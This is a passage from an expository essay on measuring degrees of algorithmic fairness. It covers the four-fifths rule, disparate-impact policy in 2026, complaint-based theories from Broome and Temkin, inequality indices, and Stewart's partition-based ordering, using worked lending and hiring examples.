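The rule ignores whether applicants are qualified, so it is a relaxed version of independence with γ = 0.8. The regulation treats it as a rule of thumb for what agencies will generally regard as evidence of adverse impact, not as a definition of discrimination or a requirement, although Baumann and Heitz call it a requirement. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged members of the group from applying. Agencies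 may also disregard a larger gap if it is based on small numbers.

An employer that fails the rule has not necessarily broken the law either. Under the guidelines, it can defend a test with a validation study, which checks whether the test measures or predicts what the job requires. The four-fifths line thus marks the point at which an employer has to justify its test. A rough number is easier to defend for that purpose than for deciding what is fair. The EEOC later published guidance on algorithmic hiring tools, reminding employers that Title VII applies to all their employment practices.

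### Statistical and practical significance

The four-fifths rule measures the size of a gap, while a statistical significance test measures how easily chance could have produced it. A gap can pass either test and fail the other, as with these two imaginary employers.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Hired from group A | 10 of 20 | 5,000 of 10,000 |
| Hired from group B | 7 of 20 | 4,700 of 10,000 |
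| Ratio of selection rates | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
| Probability of a gap this large in a fair lottery | 52 percent | Less than 1 in 40,000 |

The small employer fails the rule on very weak evidence. If it had chosen the 17 people at random, it would have failed 52 percent of the time, because only a split of 9 and 8 passes. One more hire from group B would have made the ratio exactly 0.80, which is enough to pass.

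Small samples can also hide real disparities. Suppose an employer's procedure gives each applicant from group A a 50 percent chance of a job and each applicant from group B a 35 percent chance. With 20 applicants from each group, group B's hiring rate will still be at least four-fifths of group A's about 37 percent of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* showed early on that the rule can produce large errors of both kinds. A companion paper, *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, shows how to calculate the exact probabilities of these errors when the number of hires is fixed in advance, as it is in the lottery.

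The large employer passes comfortably, although chance can hardly explain its gap. If it had hired group B at group A's rate, 300 more people from group B would have got jobs. No statistical test can determine whether that disparity is serious in practice, because with enough applicants even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. An agency that relied on statistical significance alone would fail almost every very large employer and pass almost every small one.

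It also helps to calculate a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying ratio. For the small employer, the interval is about 0.33 to 1.47, so there is too little data to tell whether the procedure is within the tolerance. For the large employer, it is 0.91 to 0.97, so the gap is very probably real but within the tolerance. The pass-or-fail view is much more plausible if "not enough data" is a third verdict.

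### Where the rule stands in 2026

The federal government is abandoning the rule. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026) that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. The office's opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind the courts.

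Its main argument is that almost every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so employers who fear liability will adjust their decisions by race to keep disparities acceptably small. The office cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

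The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. Plaintiffs would have to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one. Employers would need only a rational connection between the practice and a valid business purpose. On this reading, an employer with a plausible job-related reason for its test would not be liable even at a ratio of 0.3.

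The worry about racial balancing is serious when employers respond to a bad ratio by correcting the numbers, but weaker when they check the test instead. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate impact as a way of checking the test. Burrows argues that the legal question for any screening device, including an AI system, is whether it measures what the job requires.

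Other agencies have moved in the same direction as the Justice Department. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, and the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). In October the proposal was under White House review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule appears to have followed by early December, so the four-fifths rule has probably not been rescinded.

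Rescission would not end disparate-impact liability, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue, and courts could still consult the old guidelines. But employers would lose the standard method of defending their tests, as the National Law Review points out. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former agency leaders have called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers.

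New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, requires employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must publish each group's selection rate, or a similar rate for scores, and its ratio to the highest group's rate. The four-fifths rule uses the same ratio, but Local Law 144 sets no threshold for it, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied. The figure might still help someone suing under another law.

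### Who should set the priorities

Setting a tolerance for one criterion doesn't settle which criteria should have the narrowest margins. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) imagine a court choosing among three tools that predict whether defendants would be dangerous if released before trial. Tool A is fairly accurate but more often overstates the risk for black and male defendants. Tool B makes errors equally often in every group, but slightly more of them overall. Tool C is as accurate as A and spreads its errors as evenly as B, but it needs more sensitive personal data. The court would have to decide whether all three are fair enough.

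Bambauer and Zarsky think that lawmakers have avoided such questions. They call this the abdication problem. Governments demand accuracy, privacy, transparency and freedom from bias without ranking them, and then criticize developers for whichever one they sacrifice. The two fault the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which warns against unjustified disparities but does not specify which disparities are suspect or what would justify them.

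The Blueprint's first example is a lender that charged a graduate of a historically black university more to refinance a student loan than an otherwise identical applicant from elsewhere. The underlying study used three fictional applicants, from Howard University, New Mexico State University and New York University. Bambauer and Zarsky ask whether the accusation of racial bias would still hold if the lender gave Howard graduates the same rate as graduates of the University of Idaho, a predominantly white school whose students have similar credentials and prospects. They also ask whether it matters if black borrowers default less often than white borrowers on the same terms.

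Where the law sets no clear priorities, they want developers to make the trade-offs deliberately, and would count a system with well-considered trade-offs as "fair enough". This standard is also pass-or-fail, but it depends on how the developer weighed the options, whatever the size of any one gap. It does not excuse avoidable flaws. One medical algorithm used past health care costs to measure patients' needs, and so underestimated the needs of black patients, who had received less care for the same illnesses. Its developers could probably have reduced that bias without making the system less fair in other ways.

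This approach handles conflicts between criteria better than a fixed ratio does, because it takes into account what would be lost by closing a gap. But it leaves developers with a lot of power. A bank can weigh its options carefully and still favor itself, and the defendants affected by a pretrial tool's errors had no part in choosing it. Bambauer and Zarsky reasonably reply that someone has to choose and that lawmakers can set the priorities themselves. Until lawmakers do, "well-considered" is about as vague as the standards they criticize.

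### Objections to drawing a line

Nothing special happens at a ratio of 0.8, so the threshold can look arbitrary. A speed limit is arbitrary in the same sense, but drivers still benefit from having one that everybody knows. This justifies having some threshold in roughly the right place, but it doesn't show that the same number suits hiring, lending and detention, where mistakes do very different amounts of harm. The ratio also depends on what the lender counts. Policy 1 fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.76 if we compare approvals, but passes with 0.81 if we compare refusals.

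A line also separates cases that are almost the same. If 10,000 people apply from each group and an employer hires 5,000 from group A, the difference between ratios of 0.79 and 0.81 is 100 jobs for group B. It seems unlikely that 100 jobs turn a fair procedure into an unfair one. Even in a sample this large, an observed ratio of 0.79 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.77 to 0.82, so the employer's true ratio could easily be above the line.

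The best reply is that an agency either opens an investigation or doesn't, and that mistakes about borderline cases do little harm. This is a good reply, but it implies that the size of the gap matters after all, because such mistakes do little harm only if a ratio of 0.79 is barely worse than one of 0.81. The agency can then use the tolerance to decide when to act, but a separate account is needed of how bad each gap is.

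Perhaps the most practical worry is that people will do just enough to pass. *An analysis of the properties of a potential replacement of the four-fifths rule* (Jaikes and Rodriguez, 2024) describes firms that use professional advice to arrange workforce changes so that the results pass the legal and statistical tests. The lender could do the same with Policy 1. Approving 20 more people from group B would raise the ratio of selection rates to 0.80, but if the lender picked them at random from those it had refused, about 18 would default. Refusing 25 more people from group A would also raise the ratio to 0.80, but would help nobody in group B.

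Exact equality can be manipulated in the same way, so the tolerance is only part of the problem. Title VII also provides a partial remedy, because an employer that shows its test is job-related can still lose if it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. This gives employers a reason to keep looking for better tests. But alternatives are considered only after a plaintiff has proved a disparate impact, and a case against an employer with a ratio above 0.8 will seldom reach that stage. The Office of Legal Counsel's reading would weaken the remedy further by letting an employer reject any alternative that costs more or works less well.

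## Degree as the weight of people's complaints

An agency can tolerate small gaps between groups without knowing how bad they are, but someone comparing two systems that both fall short needs to know. One way to find out is to look at the complaints of the people who lose out. On this view, a number measures the degree of unfairness only if it rises and falls with the strength of those complaints. A complaint here is a legitimate objection to how one is treated, whether or not the person voices it or feels resentful. The philosophers John Broome and Larry Temkin developed the main versions of this idea without algorithms in mind, Broome for sharing out goods and Temkin for inequality.

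### Claims and their strength

For Broome, when several people have claims to a good, fairness means satisfying those claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is a duty owed to a particular person, so not every reason for giving someone a good is a claim. A hospital may have a reason to treat an injured surgeon first, because she can then save other patients, but it doesn't owe her that priority.

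In *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, Wintein and Heilmann (2024) give the example of Romeo, who owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. The two claims are equally strong, because Romeo promised to repay both men. If he pays Abram 10 and Benvolio 30, each gets half of what he is owed. If he pays 20 to each, Abram gets everything he is owed and Benvolio gets a third. The difference between those two shares, 67 percentage points, is a natural measure of how unfair the equal split is.

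Claims can also differ in strength. In another of their examples, Anna worked one day a week on a joint project and Beta worked three. The project is worth 20, and Beta's claim to it is three times as strong, so the fair division is 5 for Anna and 15 for Beta.

Romeo could also pay 5 and 15 and keep the rest. This would satisfy a quarter of each claim, and Broome considers it exactly as fair as paying 10 and 30. He calls fairness "only a relative matter", in a passage that *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes. On his view, even paying nobody would be fair, which philosophers call levelling down. Broome agrees that Romeo should pay what he can, but not because fairness requires it. Wintein and Heilmann think fairness does require it. On their account, Abram has an absolute claim to his 20, whatever happens to anyone else, and Romeo should satisfy such claims as far as possible before he considers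 proportions.

Many goods, such as a kidney or a job, cannot be divided. For these, Broome recommends a weighted lottery, in which each person's relative chance of winning matches the relative strength of their claim (*Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, 2016). Kirkpatrick and Eastwood object in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths of Claims* (2015) that the right weights are almost impossible to calculate.

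Those weights matter a great deal in lending. Suppose an applicant's claim to a loan is as strong as their probability of repaying it. An applicant with a 90 percent probability should then be three times as likely to get a loan as one with a 30 percent probability. A lender with a threshold of 50 percent gives the first a loan for certain and the second no chance, so nearly every credit system would be very unfair. But the lender's interest in being repaid might give it a reason to lend without giving it a duty to anybody. In that case nobody has a claim, and under Broome's theory neither of the two lending policies is unfair.

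### Sizing and adding complaints

For Broome, unfairness harms a particular person, whose claim gets less than its share. Temkin (2001), in *Inequality*, similarly analyzes inequality in terms of individual complaints. He argues that inequality is bad because it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. In his account, the best-off person has no complaint, and the worst-off person has the largest one.

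To say how bad a situation is, we have to decide how large each complaint is and how to combine them. Temkin considers measuring a complaint against the level of the best-off person, the levels of everyone who is better off, or the average. He considers combining complaints by taking only the largest, adding them all up, or adding them up with extra weight for larger ones. Together, these choices give nine combinations. In *Larry S. Temkin Inequality*, a review of Temkin's 1993 book, McKerlie (1995) notes that three more of Temkin's aspects of inequality do not use complaints.

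Three hypothetical villages have ten people each. In every village, well-off people are at level 10 and badly off people are at level 2. The villages differ only in how many people are badly off.

| | 1 badly off | 5 badly off | 9 badly off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each complaint, measured from the best-off person | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Sum of these complaints | 8 | 40 | 72 |
| Each complaint, adding the gaps to everyone better off | 72 | 40 | 8 |
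| Sum of these complaints | 72 | 200 | 72 |
| Each complaint, measured from the average | 7.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Sum of these complaints | 7.2 | 20 | 7.2 |

If we measure each person's complaint against the best-off person and add up the complaints, the village with nine badly off people is the worst. If we measure against the average and count only the largest complaint, that village is the best. If we measure against the average and add up the complaints, the evenly divided village is the worst and the other two are equally bad.

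Temkin finds something plausible in each ranking. A single badly off person seems to bear the whole burden of the inequality, like a bully's only victim. When Temkin asks audiences to name the worst inequality in history, though, they often choose medieval Europe, where a few nobles lived in luxury and nearly everyone else was poor. A village where all but one person are equal seems almost perfectly equal, whether the exception is rich or poor.

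*Gini, Deprivation and Complaints* (Cowell, 2006) shows that adding up all the gaps between people and dividing by the square of the population gives the absolute Gini coefficient, which is 0.72, 2 and 0.72 for the three villages. Dividing this by average income gives the ordinary Gini coefficient, which is about 0.08, 0.33 and 0.26. Anyone who reports a Gini coefficient has therefore rejected the view that inequality keeps getting worse as more people become badly off. Many people may judge inequality by yet another measure. *Measuring Inequality by Counting 'Complaints'* (Devooght, 2003) found that most students' answers to a questionnaire fitted a weighted sum of complaints measured from the average.

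Cowell and Ebert (2004), in *Complaints and inequality*, derived a whole family of indices from a few assumptions, such as that doubling all incomes doubles the complaints. If kᵢ is the gap between person i and the best-off person, the index is

T = (Σ wᵢ kᵢ^ε)^(1/ε),

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and ε (epsilon) sets how much large complaints dominate. Compare four people with incomes of 4, 4, 4 and 10 with four others who have 1, 7, 7 and 10. The complaints are 6, 6 and 6 in one case and 9, 3 and 3 in the other. With equal weights and ε = 1, the index is 6 for the first group and 5 for the second. With ε = 3, it is 6 and about 6.4, so the ranking reverses. As ε grows without limit, only the largest complaint matters. If ε is zero or negative, inequality vanishes as soon as the second-richest person catches up with the richest, however poor the others are.

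We can sometimes rank distributions without choosing ε. To do this, we list the complaints from largest to smallest and keep a running total. For incomes of 1, 4, 4 and 10, the totals are 9, 15 and 21. For 4, 4, 4 and 10, they are 6, 12 and 18. The first distribution's totals are higher at every step, and Cowell proves that all indices in the family then agree on the ranking, as long as they count any transfer from a richer to a poorer person as an improvement. For 1, 7, 7 and 10, the totals are 9, 12 and 15, which start above 6, 12 and 18 and end below, so the indices can disagree. Cowell's result holds only for complaints measured from the best-off person.

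### Who can complain

How serious a complaint is depends on more than the size of the gap. Temkin thinks the same gap matters more among people who are badly off. In his view, it is worse to have 1,000 when someone else has 2,000 than to have 1,000,000 when someone else has 1,001,000. McKerlie objects that Temkin relies on ratios without explaining why they matter more than differences. A lender faces the same question when it compares a gap between approval rates of 5 and 10 percent with a gap between rates of 85 and 90 percent.

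On Temkin's view, people who deserve to be worse off have no complaint, so a degree of unfairness also depends on judging what people deserve. Temkin (2014) revised the test for this in *Illuminating Egalitarianism* and now thinks that comparative fairness matters, not luck or choice. Someone who is injured while saving a drowning child can complain about ending up worse off, although they chose to help. By the same reasoning, an applicant who damaged their credit record by paying a parent's hospital bills may have a complaint about being refused a loan, while one whose record can look identical to the lender but who gambled the money away may not.

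Temkin also rejects the idea that groups can have complaints of their own. White people may be better off than black people on average, but Temkin would still oppose taking money from badly off white people to give to well-off black people, except perhaps for indirect, long-term reasons. This is a serious challenge to group fairness metrics, because a lender could close a gap in average benefits by helping only the richest members of the disadvantaged group, without helping the people with the strongest complaints.

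### Deviations from a just distribution

Hertweck and colleagues argue that theories of distributive justice describe an ideal distribution among individuals. Real systems always deviate from this ideal, and the deviations may fall more heavily on some groups than on others. In their view, group fairness metrics measure this unevenness, which they call structural injustice. A small gap between groups therefore doesn't show that a distribution is just.

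They propose a two-step test. The first step is to choose a theory of justice and measure how close individuals come to its ideal. If the system meets the ideal perfectly, the test ends there. Otherwise, the second step is to check whether the deviations fall unfairly on some groups.

One of their examples shows why the second step is necessary. A teacher gives a B to every student in one group who deserves a B, but gives a C to equally deserving students in another group. If the second group is small, grades vary little overall, and only a comparison between the groups reveals the bias. Another example shows why the first step is necessary. A bank clerk who decides on loans by tossing a coin favors neither group but ignores everything that might make an applicant deserve a loan.

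We can apply both steps to the two lending policies. Suppose that justice requires a loan for every creditworthy applicant, and that nobody else can complain about a refusal.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants refused, out of 800 | 160 | 215 | 400 |
| Share refused in group A | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| Share refused in group B | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Policy 1 and the coin both have a gap of zero between groups, but 240 more people are wronged under the coin. Policy 1 does better than Policy 2 on both steps, so on these assumptions it is fairer.

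The two steps can also conflict, and Hertweck and colleagues regard the balance between them as a moral question. One option is to consider only systems that pass the group test and choose the one closest to the ideal. The philosopher John Rawls similarly put fair equality of opportunity before improving the position of the least advantaged.

The first step also works differently for different theories. Hertweck and colleagues call egalitarianism and sufficientarianism criterion-type theories. Egalitarians want everyone to be equally well off, and sufficientarians want everyone to have enough. We can check whether a distribution meets either goal without knowing which other distributions were possible.

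Maximin, which requires making the worst-off person as well off as possible, is an optimization-type theory. If the worst-off worker earns 10 euros an hour, we can't tell whether that satisfies maximin unless we know what the lowest wage would be under every feasible alternative. A degree of maximin therefore has no fixed zero point. If an engineer builds a better model that could raise the lowest wage to 12 euros, the old system falls further short of maximin even though nobody's wage has changed.

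Maximin also allows structural injustice. Hertweck and colleagues compare two ways of distributing hourly wages of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros among six people from two equally talented groups. In one, the groups alternate along the scale, while in the other, the marginalized group has the three lowest wages. The lowest wage is 10 euros in both, so maximin does not distinguish them, but the second distribution looks much more unfair.

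Choosing a theory and a criterion still does not determine the metric. Suppose the criterion requires four equally large groups to have the same average benefit. One system gives them 0.60, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.40, and another gives them 0.59, 0.59, 0.41 and 0.41. The gap between the highest and lowest groups is 0.20 in the first system and 0.18 in the second, so the second is fairer by that metric. But the variance is 0.005 in the first and about 0.008 in the second, which makes the first fairer by variance. Hertweck and colleagues say that such metrics emphasize different aspects of the criterion, and they leave the moral differences between them to future work.

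### A case of having enough

The choice of metric can even change which group seems to be wronged. Hertweck and colleagues warn against testing for sufficientarianism by checking whether each group has enough on average, and describe two groups for which this test gives the wrong answer. To put numbers on their case, suppose a city uses a model to assign hardship payments, and each person needs 1,000 euros a month. Each group has 100 members. After the payments, 95 people in group 1 have 1,020 euros and 5 have 200. In group 2, 95 people have 980 euros and 5 have 2,000.

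| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | €979 | €1,031 |
| Share with enough | 95% | 5% |
| Average shortfall per member | €40 | €19 |

By average income, group 2 has enough and group 1 doesn't, even though 95 percent of group 2 fall short. Sufficientarians object to people falling short, so Hertweck and colleagues compare the shares of people who have enough. Only half of the population has enough, so the city fails the first step badly. At the second step, the gap between the groups is 90 percentage points, to group 2's disadvantage.

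Their criterion ignores how far people fall below the threshold. This makes sense for their example of a pill that works only if the patient takes a whole one, but much less sense for money. Someone who is 20 euros short has a small complaint, while someone who is 800 euros short may be unable to pay the rent. If we average the shortfalls over all members, group 1 is worse off, at 40 euros per member compared with 19. Economists who measure poverty often square each person's shortfall, which would make the five poorest people in group 1 count for even more. So two people can agree that everyone should have enough and still disagree about which group the city has treated unfairly.

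The second step doesn't have to demand equality either. Hertweck and colleagues discuss a proposal by Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell to require a minimum level for every group instead. The city might require that at least 80 percent of each group have enough. Group 2 would fall short, but the city could not meet the requirement by making group 1 poorer. The degree of unfairness would depend on how far a group is below the minimum, and a gap between two groups above it would not count.

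### Inequality indices as fairness metrics

*A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) compares how unfair two algorithms are by measuring how unequally each one benefits people, using inequality indices from economics. It defines a person's benefit as the prediction minus the true outcome, plus 1. In lending, the benefit is 1 for anyone the lender judges correctly, 0 for a creditworthy applicant it refuses, and 2 for someone who gets a loan but would default. The benefit thus measures how people fare compared with what their outcome would justify.

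A common index from the family they use is the generalized entropy index. If bᵢ is person i's benefit, μ is the average benefit and n is the number of people, one version is

G = (1/2n) Σ [(bᵢ/μ)² − 1].

The index is zero if everyone benefits equally, and squaring gives large departures from the average more weight. The index is the exact sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. To find the between-group part, we replace each person's benefit with their group's average and recalculate the index. The remainder is the within-group part, which comes from inequality among members of the same group.

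For the two lending policies, the results are:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average benefit, group A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average benefit, group B | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| Between-group part | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |
| Within-group part | 0.0910 | 0.1045 |
| Total | 0.0917 | 0.1045 |

Policy 2 has less inequality between groups but more inequality overall. Speicher and colleagues showed the same kind of trade-off, in which an algorithm that minimizes only the between-group part can increase the within-group part, and with it the total. This trade-off matters for Temkin's challenge. More than 99 percent of the inequality under either policy is within groups, so someone who cares about individual complaints should look at the total and prefer Policy 1, while someone concerned with discrimination between groups would look at the between-group part and prefer Policy 2.

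But the between-group part is an odd measure of discrimination. Policy 1 satisfies separation exactly, and its between-group part is larger only because group B has more would-be defaulters, some of whom get loans they won't repay. The index counts these loans as an advantage for group B. Like measures in bits, it also doesn't show which group is ahead.

### What counts as a benefit

The verdict also depends on how we measure benefit. We could instead count every loan as 1 and every refusal as 0. Or we could assume that a loan helps a borrower who repays but harms one who defaults, for instance by ruining their credit record. We might then give 2 to borrowers who repay, 1 to refused applicants and 0 to borrowers who default.

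| Measure of benefit | Total, Policy 1 | Total, Policy 2 | Between groups, Policy 1 | Between groups, Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision compared with outcome | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |
| Any loan | 0.636 | 0.782 | 0.0093 | 0.0398 |
| Loan helps or harms | 0.139 | 0.123 | 0.0035 | 0.0011 |

With the same applicants, decisions and formula, Policy 1 is fairer in both respects if any loan is a benefit, but Policy 2 is fairer in both if loans harm people who default.

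A defender of the complaint view can reply that this is how it should be. People can sensibly argue about whether default harms borrowers, and evidence about evictions, debts and credit records could help to settle the question. Metrics based on bits or ratios avoid the argument only by leaving out what the decisions do to people. This reply is strong about benefits but less convincing about justice, because evidence about borrowers cannot show whether they should have equal benefits or only enough.

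Hertweck and colleagues accept that different theories may suit different contexts, such as sufficientarianism for a scarce medicine that patients need to survive. That is plausible, but it means a degree of 0.1 for a hospital and a degree of 0.1 for a bank may measure different things. Even within one bank, whoever chooses the theory and the measure of benefit can often decide which policy ranks better. A lender that prefers Policy 1 can count every loan as a benefit, including the 240 that will end in default.

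## Degree as the range of groups and criteria covered

A lender that treats men and women equally may still treat rural applicants worse than urban ones, or black women worse than anyone else. One could therefore measure a system's degree of fairness by counting the ways of dividing up applicants for which it meets the criterion. The system either meets the criterion for a given division or doesn't, so nobody has to decide how bad a gap is or what a loan is worth to a borrower.

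### Stewart's ordering

In *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Rush Stewart (2024) defends a version of this view. It uses partitions, which divide a population into groups so that everyone belongs to exactly one. Suppose two predictors both meet a criterion for race and for sex, but only one also meets it for rural and urban people. Stewart finds it hard to deny that this one is fairer. In general, one predictor is fairer than another in an important sense if it meets the criterion for every partition that the other does and for at least one more. Some group has a complaint whenever a predictor fails the criterion for a partition, so a predictor that meets it for all partitions leaves no group with a complaint of that kind, and no predictor could be fairer by that criterion.

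Stewart uses an example with six people, three of whom reoffend, to show that calibrated scores can violate separation. The table below gives the original scores and two variants that help explain the ordering.

| Person | Group | Reoffends | Original scores | Variant 1 | Variant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | Yes | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | Black | No | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | Black | Yes | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
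| 4 | White | No | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 5 | White | No | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 6 | White | Yes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The original scores are calibrated by race, because two of the three black people and one of the three white people reoffend. But person 2, who will not reoffend, could reasonably complain about having a score of 2/3 when the white people who will not reoffend have 1/3.

Calibration by race does not guarantee calibration for other partitions. If persons 1, 2 and 4 are the men, only half of the men with a score of 2/3 reoffend, so the score overstates their risk. The original scores are calibrated for a group only if it contains all three people with a given score or none of them. Of the 203 ways to partition six people, these scores are calibrated for just two: the division by race and the trivial partition that puts everyone in one group.

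Variant 1 is calibrated for these two partitions and three more. If person 1 is the only city dweller, for example, Variant 1 is calibrated for city and country people, and the original scores are not. Variant 1 is therefore fairer than the original. So is Variant 2, which is also calibrated for five partitions, including immigrants and natives if person 4 is the only immigrant. But each variant is calibrated for partitions that the other is not, so the ordering is partial and does not rank one variant above the other. We could count partitions and call the variants equally fair, but then a division by race would matter no more than an arbitrary one.

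Comparing systems by the criteria they meet raises the same problem. Lending Policy 1 meets separation and Policy 2 meets predictive parity, so neither meets all the criteria the other does. The ordering also ignores the size of a violation. A lender whose approval rates for men and women differ by 1 percentage point fails independence for sex, and so does a lender whose rates differ by 40 points.

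### What each criterion requires at the maximum

Calibration for all partitions, the maximum degree, requires perfect prediction. This is because a group in a partition can consist of one person, and the share of people with the property in that group can only be 0 or 100 percent. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, worked out what this form of calibration and two other criteria require.

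| Criterion | Requirement if it holds for all partitions |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Everyone with the property has a score of 1, and everyone else has 0 |
| Separation, for average scores | People with the same outcome have the same score |
| Sufficiency | People with different outcomes have different scores |

If separation must hold for every way of dividing applicants into groups, any two creditworthy applicants must have the same score, because we could put each in a group of their own. Sufficiency would then rule out giving a creditworthy applicant and a would-be defaulter the same score. If we divide the applicants into those who would repay and those who would not, that score means certain repayment in one group and certain default in the other. By similar reasoning, independence for all partitions would require giving everyone the same score.

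Stewart calls these requirements the ideals of the criteria and finds only perfect prediction fully convincing. A lender can treat like cases alike by giving every applicant the same score, or by giving all creditworthy applicants one score and all defaulters a higher one. It can also give different scores to people with different outcomes while scoring everyone of one race high and everyone else low.

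Allowing a tolerance hardly makes the maximum easier to reach. One of Stewart's theorems concerns base rate tracking, a weaker criterion related to calibration, which requires the difference between average score and base rate to be the same in every group. If these differences may vary by up to ε between any two groups in any partition, and the population includes people with and without the property, then every individual score must be within ε of perfect.

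To see why, take a person with the property and a score of s, and a person without it and a score of t, and treat each as a group of one. Their base rates are 1 and 0, so their scores differ from their base rates by s − 1 and t, and these two differences are t + (1 − s) apart. Neither t nor 1 − s can be negative, so if their sum is at most ε, each is at most ε.

Conversely, if every score is within ε of perfect, the differences vary by at most 2ε. The bound cannot be lower, because scores of 0.9 for someone with the property and 0.1 for someone without it are both within 0.1 of perfect, but they differ from the base rates of 1 and 0 by −0.1 and 0.1, which are 0.2 apart.

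With a tolerance of 0.05, a lender would have to give every creditworthy applicant a score of at least 0.95 and every applicant who would default a score of at most 0.05. Stewart proves the same for calibration. For sufficiency, a tolerance makes no difference, since any tolerance below 1 still requires different scores for people with different outcomes.

Calibration across just two partitions can require perfect prediction. In one of Stewart's examples, a black man and a black woman have the property and a white man does not. Calibration by race requires a score of 0 for the white man, who is the only white person, and calibration by sex requires a score of 1 for the only woman. The black man cannot also have a score of 0, because half of the men with that score would then have the property. He is therefore the only man with his score, so calibration by sex requires it to be 1.

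### Uses of an unreachable ideal

To justify studying a maximum that no realistic system can reach, Stewart compares it to reasoning from infinite evidence. Nobody has infinite evidence, but if a method of reasoning would not bring people to agree even then, the method is probably flawed.

Stewart considers three uses for ideals. The most ambitious is to accept a criterion as necessary for fairness only if its ideal is convincing. Stewart rejects this because whatever follows from a necessary condition is also necessary. Calibration implies some very weak conditions, such as making numerical forecasts at all. If calibration is necessary, so are those conditions, even though their ideals are not convincing.

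A more plausible use is to test whether a set of criteria is enough for fairness. If a system could meet all of them for every partition and still be clearly unfair, the set is incomplete. Separation and sufficiency together fail this test, because a lender could meet both for every partition by giving a score of 0.1 to everyone who would repay and 0.2 to everyone who would default. Passing the test does not prove much, though, since calibration passes, yet the original six scores are calibrated by race and still seem unfair to person 2.

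The economist Amartya Sen has argued that knowing the ideal society does not help much in choosing between imperfect ones, and the same might be true of predictors. Stewart replies that these ideals come from the same criteria people apply to imperfect systems, but concedes that this does not fully answer the objection.

The most modest use of a convincing ideal is as one consideration among others, perhaps to break ties between similar criteria. This use is hard to object to but gives little guidance.

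### Do all groups matter?

Stewart gives three replies to the objection that only some groups matter, such as those defined by race, sex or religion. First, fairness for all partitions is one sensible notion of maximal fairness, even if there are others. Second, it leads to simple ideals, while for an arbitrary list of partitions there may be no simpler way to describe the maximum than to repeat the criterion. Third, any list will leave out groups that matter. Anti-discrimination clauses often don't mention rural people, for example, but discovering serious bias against them would still be important.

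The reply about rural people is the most persuasive. Stewart's earlier paper adds an example from Sen: if a dictator restricted the freedom of everyone born between nine and ten in the morning, the hour of birth would become an important group. This shows that any group could matter in some circumstances, but it doesn't show that every group matters now. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, point out that we could call any imperfect predictor unfair to the group of people it gets wrong. If we include such groups, only a perfectly accurate predictor can be fair to all of them. The people it gets wrong may each have a complaint, but it's hard to see what further complaint they have as a group.

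Irrelevant partitions also make the ordering less useful. Suppose one predictor is calibrated by race and sex, and another only by whether a person's house number is odd or even. Most people would say the first is fairer, but the ordering does not rank the two unless we exclude house numbers.

### Subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues consider every group that a simple enough rule can pick out from protected attributes such as race, sex and age, which is more than a short list but fewer than all possible groups. One of their examples shows why a short list is not enough. Suppose equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women apply for loans, and the lender approves all the black men and white women and nobody else. It approves half of the men, half of the women, half of the black applicants and half of the white applicants, but no black women. Kearns and colleagues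 call this fairness gerrymandering.

Stewart recounts a real case that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used to make a similar point. General Motors hired no black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it laid off workers by seniority. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, a court held that black women could sue for race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not for a combination of the two. It found no sex discrimination, because the company had hired women before 1964. Stewart proves that a predictor that meets calibration, separation or sufficiency for every combination of race and sex also meets it for race and for sex, but the reverse is not true.

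For independence, Kearns and colleagues measure the violation for a group g as its share of the population times the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate:

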